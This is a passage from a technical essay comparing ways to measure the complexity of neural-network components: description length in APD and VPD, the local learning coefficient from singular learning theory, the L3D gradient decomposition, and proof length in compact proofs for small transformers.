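4. In the same way, a component of total rank r takes log₂ C + αr bits on each input that uses it.

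Adding this up over the active components gives

log₂ C × (number of active components) + α × (total rank of active components).

The number of components and their rank are now both measured in bits, and the formula shows when merging two components shortens the message. As α increases, the two must be active together more consistently for this to happen. In the limit of large α, every component has rank one.

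The formula includes rank because the sender must transmit a separate strength for each rank-one piece. This assumes that the strengths vary independently. If one piece of a rank-two component were always twice as strong as the other, the sender could state that ratio once and then send one number per input for both pieces. The component would then take no more bits per input than a rank-one component.

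APD approximates this formula with the Schatten-p penalty, a fixed average number k of active components, and gradient estimates of the strengths. Fixing k also fixes the average number of bits used for indices, so training balances rank against reconstruction error. Braun and colleagues also tried penalising the estimated strengths directly, which would have let the number of active components vary, but this worked less well and they don't know why.

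The derivation then absorbs log₂ C into an adjustable weight, and α, which began as the number of bits per strength, also becomes adjustable. The final objective is no longer a number of bits, and the derivation doesn't determine how to weight the objective's terms.

### Grouping subcomponents in VPD

VPD trains rank-one subcomponents and leaves their grouping until afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues choose the groups by minimising a cost with almost the same form as APD's,

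Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ).

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which the network needs group i, and rᵢ is the group's total rank. The method counts a group as needed at a position if any of its members has a causal importance above 0.01 there.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain the two terms by imagining two kinds of reader. The first studies a whole dataset, receives a dictionary of all the groups at the start, and then needs only the indices of the groups in use, at log₂ k bits each. The second studies a single position and has no dictionary, so the message must include the weights themselves, whose number grows with the rank. The constant α sets how much the second reader matters. Bushnaq and colleagues care about both readers because they assume that long descriptions of a single input are hard to understand, and that reusing components makes it easier to combine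 explanations of many inputs.

The formula is nearly the same as in APD, but rank now stands for the bits needed to send weights rather than strengths. If α were the actual number of bits in the weights, it would be about 61,000 for a rank-one piece of a 768 by 3,072 matrix, compared with 13.3 for an index among 10,000 groups. Two pieces would then belong in one group only if the network needed one without the other in fewer than about one in 9,000 uses. In practice, the researcher chooses α and uses the same value for every piece, although the precision argument for the frequency penalty implies that frequently used pieces need more bits.

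The merging procedure works as follows.

1. Every subcomponent starts in its own group.
2. For each pair of groups, the method calculates how merging them would change the cost. The merged group needs one index where the two groups would have needed two, and every other group's index becomes slightly shorter because k falls by one. But the full rank of the merged group counts wherever the network needs either half.
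3. The method picks a pair at random, strongly favoring those with the lowest resulting cost. The best pair has an 18% chance and the best five together have a 63% chance. This randomness makes the method less likely to get stuck with a poor grouping.
4. Merging continues until only one group is left. The method then goes back to the point at which further merging stopped lowering the cost.

Suppose the network uses each of two rank-one pieces at 100 positions, including 40 where it uses both. Described separately, the pieces have 200 uses, and each use takes log₂ k + α bits. If they were merged into one group, the group would be used at 160 positions, and each use would take log₂ k + 2α bits. With k = 10,000, the totals are as follows.

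| α | Separate | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,858 | 2,446 |
| 10 | 4,658 | 5,326 |

The same two pieces form one component if α is 1 and two components if α is 10. More generally, let c be the share of one piece's uses at which the network also needs the other. For two rank-one pieces in equally frequent use, merging lowers the cost if

α < c/(1 − c) × (log₂ k)/2.

With 10,000 groups, c must exceed about 13% if α is 1 and about 60% if α is 10. (The paper defines the count for a merged pair as the positions that need both pieces, but this threshold follows only if one counts the positions that need either.)

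The threshold also leaves out the bits saved by shorter indices for all the other groups. Each saving is tiny, but there are nearly 10,000 of them. If all the groups are used equally often, including these savings lowers the thresholds to about 4% and 56%. With α below about 0.72, merging two pieces would reduce the description length even if the network never needs them together.

Unequal usage makes merging less likely. Suppose the network needs piece P at every position and piece Q at only some of them. Merging them makes the rank of Q count at every position. Ignoring the savings on other groups' indices, merging shortens the description only if the network needs Q at more than about 7% of positions when α is 1, or 43% when α is 10.

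The method estimates the rank of a merged group by adding the ranks of its parts. This overestimates the rank when two rank-one circuits share an input or output direction, because their sum also has rank one. With the exact rank, merging two such circuits would never increase the description length, and would reduce it if they were ever used together. The method would then recreate the components with two unrelated functions that the frequency penalty is meant to break up. Adding the ranks happens to discourage these mergers.

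The procedure also checks only whether the network needs two pieces at the same position. It can therefore miss the connection between the query and key pieces of an induction head, which are parts of one mechanism but may never be in use at the same position. Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't tune α carefully and that their components may not be the best grouping.

Grouping made different runs of VPD agree only slightly more. The average similarity of the best match between runs was 0.28 for single rank-one pieces and 0.32 for grouped components. If description length identified the network's true mechanisms, one might expect the groups to match much better than the pieces, unless the network has many equally good decompositions.

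Description length also depends on how much error the description may leave. VPD mostly sorts subcomponents into needed and unneeded, which fixes one level of detail. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a later method could predict, for each subcomponent, how accurate a description must be before it has to include that subcomponent. The same decomposition could then give a short, rough account of an input or a longer, more exact one.

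### Describing the weights or the computation

The message for an SAE describes activations, while the one behind VPD describes the weights in use. Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the whole computation, which neither message provides. Minimising the length of one of these three descriptions need not minimise the other two.

A long description of the weights can correspond to a very simple computation. Suppose one 768 × 768 matrix applies an arbitrary rotation and the next matrix reverses it, with nothing in between. Describing the rotation takes 294,528 free numbers, or about 4.7 million bits at 16 bits each. Both matrices have full rank, and a typical input involves every direction in them. But together they only copy their input, which takes almost no bits to describe.

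Conversely, the cost can stay the same when the computation becomes more complex. As shown earlier, a rank-one piece that feeds 3,072 neurons can have a simple effect or form part of a table with over a thousand entries, depending on the neurons' biases. APD treats all the biases as a single component that is active on every input, so that component's cost is the same in both cases. VPD's grouping cost depends only on usage counts, ranks and the number of groups, not on what the neurons do.

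Bushnaq and colleagues call their own explanations of the language model incomplete because of a similar gap. Their graphs show how strongly each subcomponent influences others on a given input, but not how those influences combine at the neurons.

The frequency penalty deals with one known failure of rank, but they warn that there may be others. They know of no principled, general-purpose measure that could replace both.

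## Measuring complexity by how far weights can change without harm

Description length depends on the choice of code. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed since about 2001, leads to a measure that needs no such choice. It is based on how far a network's trained weights can move before its predictions get noticeably worse. If many nearby settings work equally well, the weights don't need to be specified precisely, and the network counts as simple.

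### From a volume to an exponent

Suppose a network has a single weight w, and moving w away from its best value of 0 raises the loss by w². The loss then stays within ε of its minimum as long as w lies between −√ε and √ε. This range has width 2ε^½, which is 0.2 for ε = 0.01 and 0.02 for ε = 0.0001, so dividing the tolerated error by 100 divides the width by 10. If the loss rises by w⁴ instead, the width is 2ε^¼, which is about 0.63 for ε = 0.01 and 0.2 for ε = 0.0001.

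With many weights, the range becomes a volume V(ε) in the space of all weights. Watanabe showed that for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient (it has nothing to do with the penalty weight λ in sparse autoencoders). Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a local version, which includes only weights near one trained solution. It is ½ for the loss w² and ¼ for w⁴, and a weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. Informally, λ is the number of extra bits it takes to specify good enough weights when the tolerated error is halved.

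If changing each of d weights raises the loss quadratically, independently of the others, λ is d/2. Neural networks usually have a lower λ because changes to different weights can cancel out. For example, if the loss is (u + v)², raising u by 0.3 and lowering v by 0.3 leaves the loss unchanged, so λ is ½ for these two weights instead of 1.

Scaling the loss by a constant doesn't change the exponent. With a loss of 100w² instead of w², the range is a tenth as wide for every ε, but the exponent is still ½. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, reversible change of variables also leaves the coefficient unchanged. Rotating a transformer's residual stream therefore has no effect on λ, even though it can completely change the number of nonzero weights.

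### The coefficient in Bayesian learning

Bayesian learning starts with a probability for every possible setting of the weights and raises it for settings that predict the data well. To compare two regions of weights, one adds up, over each region, the starting probability of every setting times the probability that the setting gives to the data. Minus the logarithm of this total is the region's free energy, and regions with lower free energy end up more probable. For a region around one solution and n data points, the free energy is approximately

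n × (loss of the solution) + λ log n.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 30. The more probable solution is the one with the lower total nL + λ ln n, where n is the number of data points and L is the loss. With 1,000 data points, the totals are 569 and 697, so the simpler solution is more probable. With 100,000 data points, they are 50,115 and 49,345, so the more accurate solution is more probable. The switch comes at about 19,800 data points. *Patterning* (2026) notes that when two solutions have equal loss, λ determines which is more probable under Bayesian learning.

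The main reason for calling the coefficient λ principled is that the exchange rate between accuracy and complexity follows from probability theory, whereas researchers have to choose α in APD and in VPD's grouping step. The same λ log n term also appears in description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-part code exists whose excess length over the ideal code is λ log n, plus smaller terms. But ordinary training follows gradients and isn't Bayesian, and the theory doesn't yet explain the similar trade-offs between loss and λ that experiments have found there.

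### Half the free numbers of a low-rank matrix

The coefficient is exactly related to rank in linear networks. Take a network that multiplies n inputs by a matrix A with H rows, then multiplies the result by a matrix B to get m outputs. Suppose the data come from a matrix of rank r, the inputs vary in every direction, and the hidden width H equals r.

The network has r(m + n) weights, which can move freely in the r² directions that only mix the hidden units and leave the product BA unchanged. In each of the other directions the loss rises quadratically, which adds ½. The coefficient is therefore

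λ = r(m + n − r)/2,

or half the number of free numbers in a rank-r matrix. For a rank-one piece of a 768 by 3,072 matrix, it is 1,919.5.

Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out the coefficient for every combination of widths and rank in 2005, according to *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024). Their result agrees with the simple formula. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) gives the example of three inputs, four outputs, a hidden width of three and a rank of three, for which λ is 6, and 3 × (4 + 3 − 3)/2 is also 6. For square matrices with m rows, and H + r no greater than 2m, Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula becomes

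λ = (H + r)(4m − H − r)/8,

plus ⅛ if H + r is odd. Setting H equal to r gives r(2m − r)/2, as expected.

As the network's width increases beyond the true rank, λ rises much more slowly than the number of weights. The table shows the formula's values for the sizes used in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007), with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3.

| Hidden width | Weights | Half the weights | λ |
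|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 18 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 48 | 24 | 15 |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 16 |
| 6 | 72 | 36 | 17 |

The smallest case shows why spare width raises λ. With one input, one hidden unit, one output and a true matrix of zero, the loss is (ab)², where a and b are the two weights. The loss stays low as long as either weight is close to zero, so λ is ½. λ would be 0 if it depended only on the rank, and 1 if the loss constrained each weight separately.

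The coefficient therefore depends on both the matrix and how the network represents it. By the same formula, a rank-one 768 × 768 matrix has a λ of 767.5 in a network of hidden width 1 and 221,376 in a network of hidden width 768. If a single layer stores the matrix directly, every weight has its own effect on the output, so λ is 294,912 for every 768 × 768 matrix, including the identity matrix, a random matrix and a matrix of zeros.

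Description length overstates the complexity of an arbitrary rotation followed by its reverse, because specifying the rotation takes 294,528 numbers even though the pair only copies its input. The learning coefficient λ doesn't count those numbers, since any other invertible matrix and its inverse would work just as well. But λ for the pair is still 294,912, the highest value possible for a linear network with 768 inputs and outputs. By this measure, as by rank, copying a vector is as complex as any other full-rank operation.

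### Adding a nonlinear step

With a ReLU between A and B, we can no longer mix the hidden units freely. We can only rescale each neuron, multiplying its input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number, which gives it one free direction. If the H neurons have no biases and all do different things, λ is H(m + n − 1)/2. For ten neurons between 100 inputs and 100 outputs, this is 995, compared with 950 for the linear network.

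In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, Graziani (2026) proves a result of the same form for networks whose nonlinear steps are polynomials. At certain points, λ is half the difference between the network's number of parameters and the dimension of its symmetries. Other cases are much harder, especially when a network has more neurons than it needs, and nobody knows the exact coefficient of a large transformer. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists exact results for linear and ReLU networks but derives only an upper bound for a general class of smooth nonlinear functions.

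### From a whole model to a part

Watanabe's theory concerns a whole model, but the definition also works if most weights stay fixed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) varies only one attention head's weights and measures how the volume of good settings shrinks. This gives the weight-refined coefficient. The data-refined coefficient instead uses the loss on a chosen kind of text, and the two refinements can be combined.

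This measure could distinguish components of equal rank, as in the following example, which comes from none of these papers. In ping pong superposition with one-neuron blocks, a column of eight weights serves eight circuits and a single weight serves one, but both have rank one. If an error in any of the weights raises the loss quadratically on the inputs that use it, the refined coefficient is 4 for the column and ½ for the single weight. A penalty that summed the coefficients of the active parts would therefore favor 64 separate weights over eight columns, which rank and the importance penalty don't.

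The exact coefficient does not depend on how often the network uses each part. If a weight matters at only one position in a million, moving it by w raises the average loss by about w²/1,000,000, and the exponent is still ½. The coefficient would therefore avoid a problem with the frequency penalty, which tends to rate a simple part that is used constantly as more complex than an intricate part that is rarely used.

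The result does depend on which inputs occur at all. If the inputs to a 768 × 768 identity matrix vary in only ten directions, λ for a single layer falls from 294,912 to 3,840. This is a problem for anyone who wants complexity to be a property of the weights alone. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) describes a related problem in statistics, where a coefficient meant to help choose a model's rank depends on the true rank, which is unknown. Urdshals and colleagues see data dependence as necessary, because compressing a model always means preserving its performance on particular data, and Wang and colleagues use the dependence as a source of information.

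### Attention heads in a two-layer transformer

Wang and colleagues studied small language models with two attention layers and no layers of neurons. They estimated the coefficient of every head throughout training. Heads that ended up doing the same type of job, such as attending to the previous token, had similarly shaped curves of the coefficient over training. A clustering algorithm given only these curves sorted the heads into groups that matched the types the researchers had identified from the heads' behavior.

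In the second layer, the heads with low coefficients at the end of training did jobs that have short descriptions, such as induction. The heads with high coefficients had memorised many multigrams, which are common combinations of tokens, sometimes with gaps between them. The more multigrams a head had memorised, the higher its coefficient tended to be. The coefficient therefore tracked something close to what people mean by the complexity of a computation, which a count of weights couldn't have done because the heads are all the same size.

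The model had two induction heads with almost identical coefficients on ordinary training text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and looked at the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these passages had more punctuation and special characters.

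They also measured the coefficients on text patterns that a one-layer model can predict. Late in training, the coefficients fell most in a group of heads that included the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which had other functions by then. Surprisingly, the group also included the first layer's multigram heads, even though ablations indicated that they mainly predicted multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads were shifting from predicting simple patterns to providing input to heads in the second layer. In a further test that supported this, blocking the first-layer heads' output to a bracket-matching head in the second layer made predictions worse for nested brackets, but by the end of training had little effect for brackets without nesting.

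These are the best results so far for the coefficient as a measure of what a part does. But Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently without the whole training history. A decomposition method would need a single value from the end of training, which is less informative.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume directly when there are millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead draw random settings near the trained weights, with a probability proportional to

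exp(−nβ × loss − (γ/2) × squared distance from the trained weights).

The setting β controls how strongly the draws favor low loss, and γ keeps them close to the trained weights. The estimate of λ is nβ times the average rise in loss over the draws. If γ is zero and the loss is w², the average rise is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is ½ for any β. For w⁴, the average rise is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is ¼.

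In practice γ can't be zero, because the draws would move away to other solutions. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 300 for their language models. Even with perfect sampling, these values would give an estimate of 0.08 for a loss of w² and 0.48 for a loss of 100w², although the exact coefficient is ½ for both. The estimate therefore depends on how steep the loss is, and weights that the network rarely needs add little to it.

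The sampling is also only approximate, because the draws come from a random walk guided by gradients from small batches of data. Urdshals and colleagues ran four walks of only 100 or 200 steps each, and they list several problems themselves.

- The theorems that guarantee correct sampling make assumptions that don't hold for all neural networks.
- The estimates change with β, although in theory they shouldn't, and the one value of β that theory recommends didn't give stable results.
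- The estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which they consider unrealistic.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds that, without known values to compare with, it is hard to tell whether the random walks have run for long enough. Its exact method covers models with two parameters. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that someone also has to choose the scale, meaning how large a neighbourhood of the trained weights to consider.

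Defenders of the method point to tests in linear networks, where the exact value is known. Lau and colleagues' estimates were accurate there for networks with up to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues also trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. Settings known to push training towards simpler solutions gave lower estimates and higher accuracy on new images, even where the training loss was nearly zero in every run. Wang and colleagues argue that the order of two heads' estimates is probably right even if the values are wrong. A correct order would be enough for a decomposition method to compare two parts, but not to add up the complexity of several parts and weigh the total against reconstruction error.

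### Do models with a higher coefficient compress less?

Urdshals and colleagues looked for a check that doesn't rely on sampling. If good settings fill a large volume, one should be able to round the weights coarsely without leaving it. Comparing the volume of one rounding cell with V(ε) suggests that each of the d weights needs about

(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

bits. This argument is informal, since a long, thin region can have a large volume without having room for a cube-shaped cell.

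They tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights and published copies, or checkpoints, from throughout training. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the fewest values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. They also tried other ways of compressing or disturbing the models.

| Change to the weights | Result as the estimated coefficient rises |
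|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range chosen to minimise the loss | More values needed, almost exactly along a straight line for much of training |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | More values needed, but a worse fit to a line |
| Dropping the smallest singular values | Mostly fewer can go, but no further change late in training for the largest model |
| Random noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly less noise tolerated |
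| Random noise of the same size for every weight | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads at random, then retraining | Too irregular to compare |

For the first kind of rounding, the straight-line fits had an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit), although they leave out some checkpoints. The result for singular values, which is the most relevant to rank, suggests that a model with a higher coefficient also tends to need matrices of higher rank.

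The lines are weaker evidence than their fit suggests. Both the estimated coefficient and the number of values needed rise during training, so they could be correlated without either one determining the other. Plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves. The size of the effect also doesn't match the formula, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight for a λ in the hundreds, 6.9 billion weights and a tolerated loss of 0.5. The formula omits constants that matter at such a large tolerance, so the experiment can only test the direction of the relationship. The experiment also concerns whole models, and a single estimate for the largest took about three and a half hours on a high-end AI chip.

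### Testing the coefficient on 144 components

The most detailed test of single components is by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They measured all 144 attention heads and neuron layers of Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints, on the task of closing nested brackets. They had separately identified 26 components that carry out the task, using ablations and similar interventions.

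The definition of λ assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss, which Wang and colleagues admit is unlikely during training. Ji and colleagues answer this standard objection by replacing the usual loss with the difference between the altered model's predictions and the trained model's. This difference is zero at the trained weights and can't be negative, so the trained weights are always at a minimum.

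Ji and colleagues also found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, enough to change the model's predictions. When they pulled the samples towards the original weights strongly enough to prevent this, the samples reflected little besides that pull. They therefore kept only samples that hardly changed the predictions.

At the last checkpoint, they ranked the components by estimated coefficient and by how much removing each one changed the predictions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 on the artificial bracket strings but only 0.16 on natural text with brackets. Neither correlation shows whether λ measures complexity, because the effect of removing a component measures its importance, and a simple component can be very important.

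The results over the course of training show this difference. Close to the trained weights, the loss is almost exactly quadratic, and a direction with curvature μ adds

½ × tμ/(1 + tμ)

to the estimate, where t depends on the sampling settings. With t at 1,000, a curvature of 1 adds almost ½, a curvature of 0.001 adds ¼, and a curvature of 0.000001 adds 0.0005. For large t, the estimate is roughly half the number of directions in which the weights can't move freely. Among the 118 components outside the bracket circuit, changes in this count tracked changes in ablation effect fairly well, with a typical correlation of 0.47. For the 26 components in the circuit, the correlation was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained. A measure of complexity arguably should stay the same in that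 case.

A more serious problem is that the count did not level off as t increased. In Pythia-1B, it grew about 16-fold when t went from 10,000 to a million. It would have levelled off if some curvatures were clearly large and the rest practically zero, but there was no such gap. The number of directions that count as constrained therefore depends on how small an effect one wants to include. The terms beyond the quadratic one, which distinguish singular learning theory from older measures of curvature, changed the estimate by only about 0.03% at a t of 10,000.

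The coefficient for a group of components can differ from the sum of their separate coefficients. The eight heads in the first layer partly duplicate one another, and the estimate for all eight together was 5.8% lower than the sum of their separate estimates. During training, the sum of a similar curvature-based measure across the heads tracked the effects of ablating them separately, but not the effect of ablating all eight at once.

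### Finding parts from gradients

These experiments all measure parts that someone has already chosen. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) uses a related idea to find the parts. If a trained model's weights can change in many directions without harming its performance on the whole dataset, they should be able to change in even more directions without harming its performance on any single input. The model's performance on each input should then depend on only a few directions in weight space, and these directions are candidates for the network's mechanisms.

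Their method, L3D, works as follows.

1. It takes one input, picks a second at random, and measures the difference between the network's two outputs.
2. It computes the gradient of this difference, which shows how moving each weight would bring the first output closer to the second or further away. Comparing an output with itself wouldn't work, because the difference is then at its minimum and the gradient is zero.
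3. It describes the gradient as a combination of learned directions and keeps only those with the largest values.
4. Training adjusts the directions so that these few reconstruct the gradients as well as possible.

Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Inputs with x₂ = 0 have gradients along w₁ alone, and inputs with x₁ = 0 have gradients along w₂ alone. Two directions, one for each weight, are then enough to reconstruct all of these gradients, and each gradient needs only one of them.

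On a network that compresses five inputs into two dimensions, L3D found one direction for each input, each almost parallel to the correct weights. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output for the matching input. The reconstruction error was 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between inputs that are present together. They also report nearly perfect recovery in harder test networks, including some whose circuits share weights or have a rank above one, and preliminary results on a transformer and an image network.

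L3D tests whether an input needs a part by harmless movement instead of ablation, but it still measures simplicity by rank and the number of active parts, not by the learning coefficient. It limits each direction to a low rank, partly because full-rank directions would take too much computation and partly because Chrisman and colleagues expect circuits that are seldom active to have low rank. The researcher also chooses what share of the directions may be active.

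The gradient also describes only very small changes. If a ReLU neuron is off for some input, its weights have a gradient of zero there, even if a larger change would switch it on. Christensen and Smith note that L3D reconstructs gradients rather than weights, so its directions need not add up to the original network. A direction has no natural size, and its opposite would work equally well. Chrisman and colleagues could switch off a computation in the five-input network by moving the weights far enough along one direction, but they warn that this is less straightforward in networks with a more complicated loss.

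## Proof length as a measure of simplicity

The measures so far describe a network's weights, its activations, or how far its weights can move. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the computation itself by asking how short a proof of the network's performance can be. Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is. Someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of that work, so a short proof is evidence that the computation is simple and that someone has understood it.

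### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, vectors of 32 entries and no layers of neurons. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy and has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a figure above the true accuracy, for any weights. The second is a record of that calculation for one model. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

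The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. It gives the exact accuracy but uses no knowledge of how the model works. It also quickly becomes impossible as the sequences get longer. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, it would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

The models use a simple method that hardly depends on the order of the numbers. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 39, the 40 gets about 77% of the attention and the 39 gets most of the rest. The head then raises the output for each number in proportion to the attention it received, so 40 gets the highest output.

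A much shorter proof needs only part of this account. The head outputs a weighted average, so in the sequence 12, 40, 7, 23, a mixture of 12 and 7 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would do alone. The model must therefore be right on this sequence if it is right on every sequence that contains 40, ends in 23 and fills the other places with numbers from the original, using at most one besides 40 and 23. This means the proof has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, the proof guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4% and takes less than two minutes.

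### A nearly rank-one attention matrix

The head's attention scores form a 64 × 64 matrix, with one row for each possible last number and one column for each number it might attend to. The matrix's largest singular value averages about 7,800 and its second largest about 13, so it is nearly rank one. This is because the score depends almost entirely on the number in the column and rises steadily with it.

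A proof can calculate the rank-one part of the matrix exactly and set an upper limit on the effect of the rest. Computing the whole matrix takes a number of operations proportional to v²d, where v is the number of possible tokens and d is the width of the model. Finding the rank-one part takes a number proportional to vd². With 50,000 tokens and a width of 768, finding the rank-one part would take about 65 times fewer operations.

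The saving doesn't appear in these small models. The table gives averages for five of the proofs, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst for several quantities separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
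| Also treat the attention matrix as rank one plus a leftover | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Also use a cheaper limit on the leftover | 2 million | 31.6% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: the first two in the table and 100 variants of the shorter ones. Across the whole set, shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* treats this as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, in which a good explanation allows a better combination of the two.

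Knowledge of the model can also improve a guarantee without changing the proof's length. Suppose two parts of a model add k and −k to the same output, where k depends on the last number and ranges from −10 to 10. Their sum is always zero, but a proof that assumes the worst for each part separately must allow for a total as low as −20. If the researcher notices that both parts depend mainly on the last number, the proof can account for that shared variation once and get the correct total of zero. A version of this trick raised the guarantee in the third row from 34.9% to 70.2%.

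Another test compared models instead of proofs. Proofs that treat the attention matrix as rank one generally gave higher guarantees for models whose matrix was closer to rank one. For one family of proofs, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee. This suggests that the guarantees partly measure how well the explanation fits the model.

### The cost of leftovers without structure

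The attention matrix is a product of four smaller matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main rank-one pieces from each of the four in one model, and what remained looked like noise. The product of the four remainders has almost no effect on what the model does, but handling it adds a lot to the length of a proof. It can change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85, while the scores of neighboring numbers differ by about 7, so it is too small to reverse their order.

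A short proof is supposed to avoid multiplying the matrices out. The table shows the limits that the researchers could prove without doing so.

| How the proof limits the leftover | Largest change it must allow for |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look at the entries | 1.85 |
| Multiply all four and use only the largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 |
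| Bound every step from the sizes of the entries | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four (the root of the sum of squared entries) | 2,732 |

A limit of 97 is about 14 times the step between neighboring numbers, so the proof can't rule out that the model picks a number well below the largest. A limit of 2,732 is larger than the whole range of scores, so it proves nothing.

The limits are so loose because errors in noise-like matrices mostly cancel, but a proof must also cover the case where they don't. If two lists of 32 random signs (+1 or −1) are multiplied entry by entry and the results are added up, the total is typically about 5.7 in size, but in the worst case it is 32. A product of four matrices involves three such steps in a row, so its worst case is about 180 times the typical one.

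The leftover also adds to measured complexity when we use rank, but differently than when we use proof length. The attention matrix has a rank of at most 32, because it passes through vectors of 32 entries. If all 32 singular values are nonzero, rank assigns one unit to the main direction and 31 to the leftover. The Schatten penalty at p = ½ is less extreme, assigning about 88 to the first singular value and 3.6 to the second. The length that the leftover adds to a proof depends on how tight a bound the proof needs and on whether anyone knows a reason for the errors to cancel, not on the number of directions.

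Ablating parts like this has almost no effect on average accuracy. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. They describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", in which the unexplained parts take whatever values would harm the model most. VPD's search for harmful ablations has a similar aim, but finding a harmful combination does not show that nothing worse is possible, which a proof has to show.

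Whether the leftover should count depends on what the measure is for. It contributes little to what the network computes but makes that computation much harder to prove things about. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with arguments about typical behavior.

The copying step is the other part that makes the proof long. The matrix that turns attended numbers into outputs acts roughly like an identity matrix, because for numbers above about 6 the largest entry in each row is on the diagonal. But it copies 64 numbers through only 32 dimensions, and the researchers don't know how it manages this. They found no way to check the matrix without multiplying it out, so the total proof length still grows with v²d even when the attention scores take little computation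 to check. Copying therefore looks complex here by proof length, as it does by rank, although a better explanation could shorten the proof, whereas it couldn't lower the rank of an identity matrix.

### Addition by adding up rectangles

Those models have no neurons, and neurons are where rank is least informative. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the same measure to a transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. The transformer adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles and that the neurons double the angle they receive, but they had checked this only by running the neurons on every input.

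Yip and colleagues explained how the doubling works. For inputs a and b, the network uses four frequencies k, all multiples of 2π/59, and does the following for each.

1. It averages the points on a circle that represent a and b, which gives a point in the direction k(a + b)/2 or the opposite one.
2. Neuron i has its own angle φᵢ and outputs approximately ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)), times a factor that depends on a − b.
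3. The neuron then adds to the score of each possible answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φᵢ). The angle here is almost exactly twice the angle in the previous step.

The angles φᵢ are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons is close to an integral that has an exact solution:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The result is largest when c is the right answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. When a, b and c are all 0, for example, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons would give 0.785, 16 would give 0.693 and 32 would give 0.673.

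This explanation allows a bound on the error for all inputs at once. The relevant curve is never steeper than 2, so each rectangle's width and position bound its error, whatever a, b and c are. Computing the bound takes one pass over the 512 neurons, while running all 59² = 3,481 inputs would take about 1.8 million neuron evaluations.

The true error was 3% to 5% of the average size of the integral, while the upper limits from the short proof were 48% to 70%. These limits are informative, since only a limit of 100% or more would be worthless, but they are more than ten times the true error. Yip and colleagues say the limits are this loose because they don't fully understand how the rectangles compensate for one another, for example when too many in one region offset too few in the next.

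They trained 150 more models. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. For 82% of the frequencies in those 100 models, the true errors were below 0.1. The median limit in these cases was 47% of the worthless level.

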